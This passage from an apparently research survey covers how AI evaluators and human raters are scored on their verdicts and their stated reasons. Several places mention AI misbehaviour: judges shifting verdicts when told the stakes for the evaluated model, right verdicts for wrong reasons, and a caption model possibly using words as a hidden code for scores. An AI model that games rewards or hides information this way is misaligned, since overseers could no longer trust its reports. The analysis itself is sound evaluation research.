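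Xu and colleagues then had GPT-4o check whether six evaluators had used the right criterion when they picked the right answer, based on their explanations. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average when a right answer counted only if the criterion was also right. The evaluators mostly had the right reasons on refusals and faithfulness, but did worse on completeness and conciseness.

The scores are from early 2025 and probably out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each agree with 96% of the labels on JudgeBench, whose comparisons include no context about a user. Judges that strong would presumably beat o1 on ContextualJudgeBench as well. It is less clear that they would follow an unusual order of priorities, since the safety judges had the most trouble where the instructions departed from what the judges had learned.

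The benchmark also leaves out most of what the shopkeeper's case involves. It applies the same order of priorities to every user, so it can't test whether an evaluator would adapt to a user who wanted every detail and didn't mind the length.

### Photographs and their scenes

*ScenePercept* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ScenePercept-Bench, a benchmark of 23,100 photographs that people uploaded to Amap, Alibaba's map service. The photographs are not AI-generated, but the same problem arises, because vivid colours may improve a view of a lake but make an information board harder to read.

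The photographs fall into 21 categories and 105 types of scene. Each has an overall score, a written rationale and scores for 15 attributes, which cover visual quality, aesthetics and how well the picture conveys its subject. The annotators were given the type of scene when they scored each photograph, as in Kerkouri and colleagues' proposal for separate scores by purpose, but almost all of them were language models. Qwen and Gemini models scored the images first, and GPT-5.3 then corrected the attribute scores and calculated a new overall score.

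People inspected all 23,100 images, removed those with watermarks and checked that the explanations matched the pictures, but they scored only 1,500 images. On this sample, GPT-5.3's final scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, and 96% were within half a point. That agreement is strong, but the other 21,600 images have no human scores.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, and trained it to copy the labels on 10,500 annotated photographs. They then refined it with reinforcement learning on another 10,500, using several assessments of each photograph and three rewards. Two of the rewards were for giving scores close to the label and for putting pairs of photographs in the right order.

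The third reward is for calibration across scenes, and it addresses a model that is too generous to one type of scene and too harsh on another. For photographs A and B from different types of scene, the calculation is

error = (predicted score of A − average predicted score of B) − (label of A − label of B)

reward = e^(−error² / 0.08)

Suppose a menu has a label of 3 and a landscape has a label of 4, and the model scores them 2.8 and 4.3. Both scores are fairly close to their labels, so the accuracy reward, e^(−error²), is 0.96 for the menu and 0.91 for the landscape. But the scores are 1.5 points apart when they should be 1 point apart, so the calibration reward is only 0.04. Scores of 3.3 and 4.3 would have earned a calibration reward of 1, because both are too high by the same amount, 0.3.

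| Evaluator | Rank correlation with the labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.763 |
| After training on 10,500 labels | 0.841 |
| After training on 21,000 labels | 0.846 |
| Reinforcement learning without the calibration reward | 0.892 |
| Reinforcement learning with all three rewards | 0.907 |

The calibration reward accounts for 0.015 of the final score. Leaving out either of the other two rewards lowered the score by 0.009, so all three seem to help a little. Most of the improvement came from training on the labels and then from reinforcement learning in general.

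The trained model also beat GPT-5.3 on the photographs with human scores, by 0.895 to 0.756. Gemini-3-flash had a rank correlation of 0.93 with human scores when it was used as an annotator, but it scored only 0.70 on the human-scored photographs when it was one of the models being tested. Xia and colleagues do not explain the difference in the main text. Different instructions could be responsible, in which case the untrained models' scores may reflect the prompts as much as the models.

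To test whether the trained model used the context, the researchers hid the specific scene type at test time. The rank correlation fell from 0.907 to 0.869. A small drop is unsurprising because the image itself can reveal the scene type, as a photograph of a menu does. When the researchers instead gave the model a wrong scene type from the same category, the correlation fell to 0.701, which shows that the model used the description.

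It is harder to tell whether the model used the scene type correctly, because each photograph appears in the dataset with only its own scene type. A picture of a restaurant's dining room should score lower if it is meant to show what is on the menu, but no human has scored it for that purpose. The drop to 0.701 could therefore mean that the model sensibly applied a new standard, or that the false label made its scores less accurate. The dataset can show that people (or rather, models checked against people) judge different pictures by different standards, but not that the same picture deserves different scores for different purposes.

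### Measuring sensitivity to context

A metric of context sensitivity must reward changes in a judge's assessments that the context warrants and penalise those it does not. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues found unwarranted changes. When they told judges what their verdicts would mean for the future of the model under evaluation, the judges' assessments of the same 1,520 responses shifted, although nothing about the users had changed.

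Alloula and colleagues measure a flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ between two policies. It doesn't show whether the right verdicts changed, so they also report accuracy. For example, a judge might get 1,000 prompts right under an old policy, then change 50 verdicts under a new policy that should reverse 150, for a flip rate of 5%. If all 50 are among the 150, the judge has made a third of the changes it should have. If they are spread evenly over the 1,000 prompts, only seven or eight of the changes are right, and the judge would have been more accurate if it had ignored the new policy.

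Subtracting one rate from another separates the two cases:

sensitivity = share of warranted changes that the judge makes − share of the other verdicts that it changes

The first judge scores 33% − 0% = 33%, and the second scores 5% − 5% = 0%. A judge that never changes its verdict also scores zero, as does one that always changes it. Pairs like the pineapple essays can test for warranted changes, while shuffled explanations and irrelevant facts about the judge's situation can test for unwarranted ones.

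For scores instead of verdicts, the size of the change matters too. If s(x, c) is the average human rating of item x in context c, and ŝ(x, c) is the evaluator's score, the error for a change of context from c to c′ is

|[ŝ(x, c′) − ŝ(x, c)] − [s(x, c′) − s(x, c)]|

This resembles the calibration reward, but it compares one picture in two contexts, so people must rate the picture for both. If film-makers give the street scene 4.5 and shopkeepers give it 1.5, the right change is −3. An evaluator that goes from 4.2 to 3.7 has moved in the right direction, but only by 0.5, so its error is 2.5. If the evaluator learns only that the shopkeeper's name is Anna, and she hasn't asked for it on the sign, the right change is zero and any change in the score counts as error.

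## What happens when human raters are asked for their reasons

Raters who explain their scores could supply part of what the average leaves out. Before relying on these explanations, a developer needs to know whether asking for them changes the judgements, and whether people can accurately report their reasons.

### Labels with evidence attached

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of asking raters for their reasons, using a task from search-engine research. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read a web page and decided whether it was relevant to a search, choosing from four labels between "definitely not relevant" and "definitely relevant". In one version they only chose a label. In another they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. Both versions paid five cents a page. For each version, the researchers collected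 five judgements of each of 700 pages and compared them with the official judgements from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems.

| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

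The figures for accuracy and agreement treat each page as either relevant or not. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

The researchers ignored the pasted sentences when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came from having to provide them. The requirement may have made people read more of the page. It also made random clicking less attractive, because finding a believable excerpt for a random label takes about as much work as doing the job honestly. Carelessness probably explains much of the difference, so raters who already work carefully would have less to gain. TREC's assessors had judged 54% of the pages relevant, so a worker who always answered "relevant" would have scored 54%, not far below the 65% in the table.

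The times make the method look slightly better than it is because they come from workers who judged at least 20 pages. These workers made up 8% of the workforce but supplied about half the judgements. Even they took longer to reach full speed when they had to find an excerpt. In an earlier study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), trusted annotators needed about twice as long to label film reviews when they also highlighted the phrases that supported their labels.

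Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, checked whether the excerpt version had simply attracted more experienced workers. They had lost more than half the original data by then, but in what remained, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. The least careful workers may still have seen the extra requirement and gone elsewhere. That would also help a developer, but it wouldn't mean that giving reasons improves anyone's judgement.

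Using the excerpts to filter judgements has had mixed results. When McDonnell's team discarded judgements whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts, the accuracy of five combined judgements rose from 92% to 96%. Similar filtering lowered accuracy in their larger follow-up, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 25,000 judgements.

Showing the excerpt to another person looks more promising. In a pilot test, one worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but the excerpt they pasted in was about dogs that all needed a new home. A reviewer who saw both noticed the contradiction and corrected the label. In the main experiment, one judge and four reviewers together reached 96%, compared with 92% for five people who each supplied an excerpt independently.

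A rater can quote an excerpt to show that a page contains something relevant, but no excerpt can show that the whole page contains nothing relevant. Workers who rejected a page often pasted in whatever it was mainly about, and some wrote "N/A". The street scene would pose the same problem, because a rater can't point out a missing crowd by clicking on it.

### Explanations in the rater's own words

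Free-form explanations have improved accuracy less than excerpts have. In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), crowd workers label items, explain the labels they disagree about and then read each other's explanations. Kutlu and colleagues report that writing the explanations did not improve accuracy on its own. They also describe an experiment in which workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more plain labels raised it further.

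People may also put little effort into explanations that nobody checks. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial with people who wrote reading-comprehension questions. The comparison with raters is loose, because these people were writing content. One group also had to explain, in one to three sentences, how to reach the right answer and what made the question hard. The researchers hoped this would make the questions harder, but it didn't. Among questions where all the human checkers agreed, a language model correctly answered 93% of those from this group and 92% of those from the group that gave no explanations.

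About 48 of the 100 explanations that Nangia and colleagues sampled were copies or near-copies of others. Nearly all of these were trivial, such as the remark that the question needed "good and deep knowledge". The other explanations were mostly specific and sensible. Nobody had screened the explanations or paid extra for good ones, so a stricter project might get much better results. A person has to read an explanation to check it, unlike an excerpt, which software can look for on the page.

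### Two datasets that record reasons

HelpSteer3, which Nvidia released in 2025, contains comparisons of two chatbot answers to the same request. The requests cover general conversation, programming, science and several languages. Expert annotators said which answer they preferred and by how much, and wrote down their reasons.

Free-form explanations are hard to compare, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took 250 examples from each of the four areas and had GPT-5 split the explanations into separate points. They told it to keep concrete reasons backed by evidence and to drop generic subjective remarks. They checked 93 of the results by hand and judged them faithful to the originals. They then kept only examples with three to seven points, because very short and very long lists often came from poor feedback.

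In one of these examples, a user wants powerful adverts for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Answer A consists of four slogans with hashtags. Answer B has three slogans under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotator preferred B, for reasons that GPT-5 reduced to four points:

| Recorded point | Can someone else check it? |
|---|---|
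| A leaves out the product's name, "Tips" | Yes, if "Tips" is the product's name |
| A uses hashtags, which are unsuitable for adverts | The hashtags are there, but their suitability is a matter of opinion |
| A exceeds 100 characters, counting hashtags | Yes, if the limit means characters |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes |

With their hashtags, three of the four slogans in A are over the limit, at 119, 105 and 120 characters. Without the hashtags, all four fit within it. The user didn't say whether hashtags counted, or whether the limit was in characters. So even a reason that anyone can check may depend on a guess about what the user wanted.

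For creative writing, Wang and colleagues had people write the separate points themselves. Three annotators worked on each of 350 examples, and the team removed every example on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes about two fifths of the examples in a field where honest disagreement is common.

Q-Reasoning is a dataset of reasons for judgements of pictures, most or all of them ordinary photographs. In *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 1,495 images from two existing image-quality datasets and a public photo library. About 300 people recruited online completed a short tutorial with six example images, then answered in their native language. Each person judged at most 15 images, to limit fatigue, and each image had at least three judges.

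Each person named the subject of the picture and gave it an overall score. They then described what helped the picture and what hurt it, rated how much each had mattered, suggested improvements and rated the ideal quality. The descriptive part of one record reads roughly as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Subject | A dog inside a vehicle |
| What helped | The dog is clear, the composition is interesting, and the dog has an excellent expression as it looks out of the window |
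| What hurt | The dog is in a dark place, and there is something unidentifiable in the corner |

Some records are of little use. One person said the flaw in a photograph of a city street in low sunlight was that no "specific activities or schedules" were planned. Perhaps the person misunderstood the question, or the translation garbled the answer.

Because people rated how much each feature mattered, we can check whether their reasons fit their scores. The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how much people thought the good features had helped, but only 0.07 with how much they thought the flaws had hurt. Li and colleagues point out that a picture can score well despite its defects, which is plausible. But people may also have named a flaw because the form asked for one, whether or not it had affected their score.

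### Do people know why they prefer something?

Psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately report the reasons for their judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited differences in quality that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

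Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour closely resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people often infer a plausible cause for their judgements, as they would for a stranger's, rather than observing the real one. If so, a rater's explanation may be no better than a well-informed guess by someone else.

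Newell and Shanks (2014) defend the shoppers in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. People who look along a row from left to right may compare each pair with the previous one and keep the newer one unless it seems worse. They would then end up on the right without using position as a reason, so it would be fair of them not to mention it. This explains why the shoppers didn't mention position, but not why they reported differences in quality that didn't exist.

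Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants picked the more attractive face from each pair of photographs. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases they readily gave reasons, sometimes praising a feature that their real choice lacked. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

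In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and had to explain ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as the one they had chosen. People raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected to any. Their explanations for the swapped answers were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write.

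In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the Devil's association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how little people know about their preferences. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so many of the pairs may have been close to ties. People are better at noticing when somebody reverses their moral opinions. They detected between a third and a half of such swaps, according to Wu's account of that research.

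Some participants also noticed more than they wrote down. Two in five showed some awareness of the swaps, counting a questionnaire at the end. Some explanations of swapped answers fitted the original choice better than the displayed one. A paid online worker who thinks the website has a fault may carry on without mentioning it, and recent measurements of pupil size suggest that some people register a swap without reporting it. But someone who notices the swap and explains the wrong answer anyway still adds a false explanation to the dataset.

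Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) give a better reply in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* They repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped participants recall, step by step, how they had decided. After this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. People can apparently explain a choice much better when someone helps them recall how they made it, though few annotation projects could afford an interviewer.

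Asking for reasons may also change the preference itself. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who gave no reasons. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit.

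Students and experts may reasonably like different jams, just as the crowd workers and photographers in the study by Hosu and colleagues had different views of blur. A later experiment by Wilson and others (1993) used the participants' own satisfaction as the measure instead of agreement with experts. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less happy with it a few weeks later.

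McDonnell's workers, by contrast, did better when they had to give evidence, possibly because they were asked a different kind of question. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how well others would like some adverts, but better at estimating factual quantities. Whether a page has information about adopting dogs is much closer to a question of fact than how good a jam tastes.

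### Faults in the content and reports of taste

A rater can give a reason that accurately describes the content but doesn't explain their choice. For example, the answer that calls Lucifer a planet is right about how bright Venus is, which anyone can verify. But its accuracy on this point can't be why the participant chose the other answer.

The psychological objection therefore matters less for reasons like "the text exceeds 100 characters", because anyone can count the characters without trusting the annotator's self-knowledge. The slogan would still be too long even if the annotator had actually disliked its tone and used the length as a respectable excuse. Gibberish on a sign or a false date can also be checked independently. Once someone has checked such reasons, a developer can use them as a list of faults for an evaluator to look for.

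The objection does apply to how much each reason mattered. The four points about the adverts don't show which one decided the annotator's judgment, or whether any of them did, and the annotator may not know either. To find out how much an overlong slogan matters, a developer would do better to show people slogans that differ only in length and see which they prefer.

"It feels warmer," by contrast, is a report about the rater, and these experiments cast doubt on such reports. The report may still be useful. If several people independently call one answer warmer, they are probably responding to something in it. But that doesn't show that warmth made them prefer it, and they may all be repeating the same plausible theory. A developer could test this by rewriting the colder answer in a warmer tone, without changing its content, and asking new raters to compare the two versions. Another test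 is whether a person who cites warmth today chooses warmer answers next week. If so, the reason helps predict their choices, even if it poorly describes what went on in their head.

The order of the questions should probably also depend on whether raters are checking facts or judging taste. For facts, it makes sense to ask for the evidence along with the label. For taste, the jam experiment suggests recording the score first and asking for reasons afterwards, or asking only some of the raters for reasons. This would keep the request for reasons from distorting the recorded scores, but it wouldn't make the explanations more reliable.

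Many reasons mix fact and taste, like the complaint about hashtags in adverts. An annotation form could ask for the two parts separately, so that someone can check that the hashtags are there and other raters can say whether they mind them. Wang and colleagues' instruction to drop generic subjective remarks partly separates the two and makes their lists easier to defend, but it also makes the lists less useful for choosing between two stories without mistakes when one is more fun to read.

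## Scoring an automatic evaluator on its reasons

Researchers can also use human reasons to test automatic evaluators. If a person wrote down the faults of the answer they rejected, a researcher can check whether the evaluator found the same faults or chose the same winner for other reasons. Outcome accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the verdict.

Wang and colleagues turned this check into a metric called rationale consistency, the share of the human reasons that the model also gives. They use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect its own goals, but their usage implies no such intention and includes a model that guesses well from superficial clues.

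### From two lists to a percentage

The human reasons come from the explanations in the HelpSteer3 comparisons, which GPT-5 split into separate points. There are 4.4 points per comparison on average. The evaluator under test reads the request and both answers, lists five reasons in order of importance, and then names a winner. Another language model compares this list with the human reasons. One of the evaluator's reasons scores 1 against a human reason if it makes the same point with the same key evidence. It scores 0 if it contradicts the point or is too vague to locate the fault. Partial matches score 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

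Each reason can count towards only one match. If a model writes that an advert "leaves out the product's name and runs over the limit", and the human list has these as separate points, the model gets credit for only one of them. This prevents a model from covering the whole human list with one broad complaint, but it also penalises a model that puts two real faults in one sentence.

For comparison k, let Sₖ be the highest total score that any one-to-one pairing of the two lists can achieve, and let Hₖ be the number of human reasons. Over N comparisons,

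rationale consistency = (S₁/H₁ + S₂/H₂ + … + S_N/H_N) / N

In the "Tips" example, OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose advert B, as the annotator had. The reasons o3 gave included the missing name, the broken limit and the absence of "in advance" from B. These matched three of the four human reasons, so o3 scored 75%.

The smaller o3-mini scored 0%. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and noted that B's heading described the adverts as under 100 characters, while A gave no character count. It apparently relied on the heading instead of checking the length, so it might also have accepted 200-character slogans under the same heading. A more lenient matching model could have given it 0.25 for mentioning the limit, but that would have raised its score only to 6%.

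### The test of 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models, and the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Models with higher outcome accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency too, but with large exceptions. For example, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, though their outcome accuracy was similar. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on outcome accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. A developer choosing a cheap evaluator by outcome accuracy would have missed both differences. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

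It is hard to know how bad 40% is, because the main results include no human score for comparison. A second HelpSteer3 annotator might also fall far short of 100%, since annotators often notice different things. Even the skilled groups in Popov and colleagues' translation study missed many of each other's errors. The limit of five reasons also lowers the maximum score, since a model can recover at most five points from a list of seven, or 71%.

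Two checks suggest that the metric is fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 instead of a Qwen model to match the lists, the tested models' scores differed by only about 0.006 (R² = 0.983). However, two language models could share the same mistakes, so people would have been a better check. The ranking of models on HelpSteer3 also had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on creative writing, where different annotators had supplied the reasons. But the researchers had removed the creative-writing examples on which annotators disagreed, so the correlation doesn't show how stable the metric is when people disagree about a story.

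### Reasons that earn nothing

An evaluator gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotators left out. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggests the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" as a figure of speech. The other replies that no source supports the story. The annotators preferred the second answer, and their combined list of reasons includes the criticisms that the first answer's claim is unsupported and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. DeepSeek-R1 defended that discussion, chose the first answer and scored 0%. The lack of a source was a fault, but someone could reasonably value an explanation of how the rumour might have started.

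GPT-5's instructions for splitting the explanations removed other reasons. It was instructed to keep only problems and errors, so an evaluator that prefers an answer for its wit gets no credit for mentioning it. It was also instructed to ignore points on which the annotators contradicted each other, so the main dataset leaves out some disagreement too, even though it keeps the comparison. GPT-5 could also add details from the two answers to make a vague complaint concrete, so some of the "human" reasons may be more precise than what the annotators wrote.

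A model could also score well and still judge badly, because the metric doesn't include the verdict. A model that listed all four faults in the adverts and then chose A would score 100%. The metric gives every reason equal weight, so the missing name and the unsuitable hashtags each count for a quarter of the score.

### Rewarding reasons during training

Wang and colleagues next used the human reasons to train two evaluators, based on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. The ordinary reward was 1 for picking the right winner and 0 for picking the wrong one. The new reward was this number multiplied by a score for the evaluator's reasons.

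The reason score is average precision, a measure from search-engine research that rewards a list for putting its matches near the top. At each match, one calculates the share of reasons so far that have matched. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. If the first and third reasons match and there are four human reasons, the score is

(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

Matches at ranks 1 and 2 would give 0.50, and matches at ranks 4 and 5 only 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero however good the reasons are. The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the models then gave verdicts that contradicted their reasons.

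This reward gives the model some incentive to keep listing reasons, because the limit of five did not apply during training and unmatched reasons at the end of a list do not lower the reward. In the example above, a lucky third match at rank 10 would add 0.075. The limit at test time stops long lists from inflating the reported consistency.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained evaluators on RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and misleading differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions of knowledge and reasoning. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

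| Evaluator | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The paper reports that both gains on JudgeBench are above 7 points, but its table shows a gain of 6.3 for the larger model. The results are still good evidence for recording reasons, because training on reasons helped the evaluators pick the right answer on two benchmarks that don't score explanations.

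It is less clear that the reasons had to come from people. The new reward can take many values between 0 and 1, which gives the training algorithm more information than a simple right or wrong. Reasons written by a language model might have helped as much, and a comparison with such reasons would have tested this.

The researchers also measured rationale consistency before and after training, using a different matching model from the one that had supplied the rewards:

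| | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts × reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone improved the verdicts but made the reasons less like people's. The evaluator checked less and relied more on general remarks, such as calling one answer "more detailed". The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to 0.05%. The method itself caused part of this fall, because the human lists contained only faults, so praise was unlikely to match them.

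On creative writing, the combined reward raised consistency by only 1.4 points over the untrained model. Yet when each evaluator was used as the reward model for a new chatbot, creative writing benefited most. On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, the chatbot trained with the reason-based evaluator scored 69% on creative writing, and the one trained with the verdict-only evaluator scored 62%. On the other hard prompts the scores were 21% and 19%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing prompts contain hidden constraints, such as required elements and strict word limits, which a careful evaluator checks. This is plausible, and would mean the gain came from checking facts about the text rather than from matching people's taste in stories.

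### Shared words and a model's own captions

Li and colleagues, who collected the Q-Reasoning dataset, compared reasons more simply, by counting shared words. Their measure, ROUGE-1, is the fraction of words in the human explanation that also occur in the model's text. A repeated word is matched only as many times as it occurs in the model's text.

A vision-language model trained on 7,058 photographs, 482 of which had human reasons, scored 0.512 for its explanations on the other 1,013 photographs in Q-Reasoning. A similar model trained without the human reasons scored 0.443.

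A model can easily score well on word overlap without good judgement. If a person writes "The dog is in a dark place", a model that writes "The dog is not in a dark place" scores 1, because its sentence contains all seven of the person's words. Li and colleagues give a real case in which an older model, Q-Instruct, wrongly described a dog as blurred and still got credit because the human annotation mentioned background blur.

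Long explanations also have an advantage, since the score doesn't penalize extra words. For the photograph of the dog in a vehicle, Q-Instruct wrote 35 words and scored 0.20, while the new model wrote about 250 and scored 0.71. The new model first wrote that the darkness "does not impact the main details", then that dark tones "may obscure some texture and detail". It also listed sharp contrast as a strength and a lack of contrast as a flaw. An explanation that includes opposing judgments has a good chance of containing the annotator's words.

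Li and colleagues also used a test that needs no human explanation. The model writes a caption for the photograph, then scores the photograph again from the caption alone. Training rewarded the model when the second score was close to the average human rating. The next table gives the word overlap and the average rank correlation with human ratings on six image datasets.

| Training | Word overlap | Correlation, scoring from the image | Correlation, scoring from the caption |
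|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.443 | 0.789 | 0.724 |
| With human reasons | 0.494 | 0.805 | 0.743 |
| With caption scoring | 0.457 | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| With both | 0.512 | 0.832 | 0.771 |

If a model can recover the score from its own caption, the caption contains the relevant information, but it may still be inaccurate. The same model writes and reads the caption, so it could learn to call every good photograph "vibrant" and every bad one "subdued", whatever their colours. The researchers told it to describe only visible content, which should stop it from stating the score in the caption but not from using such words as a code for the score. It would be a better test to have a person or an unrelated model score from the captions.

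Adding human reasons to caption scoring raised word overlap by 0.055 but raised the image-based correlation by only 0.001. Li and colleagues acknowledge that more human-like reasoning did not always improve the scores. This contrasts with the gains on JudgeBench, perhaps because fewer than 7% of the training photographs had human reasons, or because word overlap is a poor measure of whether a reason is right.

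### Two measures in one contest

*NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that measured reasons in two ways. Each item was a pair of good photographs of the same scene, taken with different cameras or phones. Professional imaging designers had picked the better photograph and explained why. The teams had 100 pairs for training, 102 for validation and 101 for the final test.

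The first measure averages two word-overlap scores, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, which reward shared phrases and word order. It counts only when the model picks the right photograph, so a team can't earn points for an eloquent defence of the wrong one. On the validation pairs, the total score was

accuracy × (0.7 + 0.3 × word overlap)

In the final test, a language model scored each explanation from 0 to 1, and the organisers added half of that score to the evaluator's total, whether or not its choice was right. The language model compared the evaluator's explanation with the expert's, checking for the same visual aspects and the same conclusions about them, and penalised irrelevant detail.

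| Team | Validation accuracy | Word overlap | Test accuracy | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH-VQA | 91.2% | 0.205 | 71.3% | 0.446 |
| VCIP Pi Group | 93.1% | 0.110 | 67.3% | 0.554 |
| LZ | 82.4% | 0.156 | 72.3% | 0.401 |

The two measures ranked VCIP Pi Group very differently. Of the ten teams on the leaderboard, it had the second-lowest word overlap on the validation pairs but the highest judge's score on the test pairs. The change of photographs between the two sets is unlikely to explain such a reversal. The team's explanations probably made many of the experts' points in other words.

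LZ made the most correct choices in the final test but finished that phase fourth. VCIP Pi Group came first with five fewer correct choices, because its lead over LZ on the judge's score counted for about as much as ten correct choices. Whether the judge's score should count for that much depends on what the evaluator is for. A phone maker that wants to know what to fix might accept this weighting, while one that only needs to identify the better photograph would not.

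In one published example, two photographs show a vending machine. The expert found their overall clarity similar and preferred B because the water bottles in A's machine looked dirty and had black edges. LZ's model also chose B, so it gets full credit for outcome accuracy, even though its reasons were that B was sharper overall and less noisy.

Some teams produced good explanations using a model that did none of the judging. One team, dr0strange, computed six standard quality scores for each photograph and had a small classifier choose the winner from them. A language model then received the photographs and the choice, and wrote the explanation. IH-VQA, the overall winner of the contest, also used one set of models to choose and another to explain. The contest allowed this, but the resulting explanations were written to justify a choice that a different model had made.

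The judge's instructions are also stricter than rationale consistency about reasons the expert omitted. To get full marks, a model must cover only the aspects the expert covered, so a correct remark about something else could lower its score. A model therefore scores higher by predicting what this kind of expert usually mentions than by reporting everything it detects.

### Completeness, accuracy and reasonableness

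A judge that has no human explanation for comparison may also give an explanation a high score because it is fluent. *Q-Ponder* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade explanations of image quality from 0 to 5 for completeness, accuracy and reasonableness. A complete explanation covers the major distortions from different angles. An accurate one identifies the dominant distortion and its severity. A reasonable one is coherent, free of invented details and consistent with the image.

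The researchers used images that someone had damaged deliberately, by adding blur or noise for example, so the type of distortion was known. They began with a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trained it to copy explanations from a larger one. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards only for a score close to the average human rating and for the correct output format. These are the average grades over six datasets:

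| Stage | Completeness | Accuracy | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| After copying explanations | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Before training, the model had high grades for completeness and reasonableness, although it often got the main distortion or its severity wrong. A model can earn a high completeness grade by mentioning sharpness, colour, noise and composition every time, and a well-written mistake can seem reasonable. The untrained model's three grades average 3.7 out of 5, so someone who looked only at the average might miss these errors.

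Accuracy is the most useful of the three criteria because the judge can check it against a known distortion. But the researchers created the severity labels by dividing the average ratings into five equal bands, from "slight" to "extreme". A model that predicts the average rating well can therefore choose roughly the right label, even if it has learned nothing new about the distortion.

This may help explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found that training on outcomes alone made reasons worse. Cai and colleagues rewarded only the score and the format, yet their model's reasons seemed to improve. Part of that improvement may be that the reasons restated the predicted rating in words. Their reward also depended on how close the score was, which makes shortcuts harder than when a model chooses between two answers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a single model did all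 the grading and that neither people nor another model checked it.

### Matching lists of faults in videos

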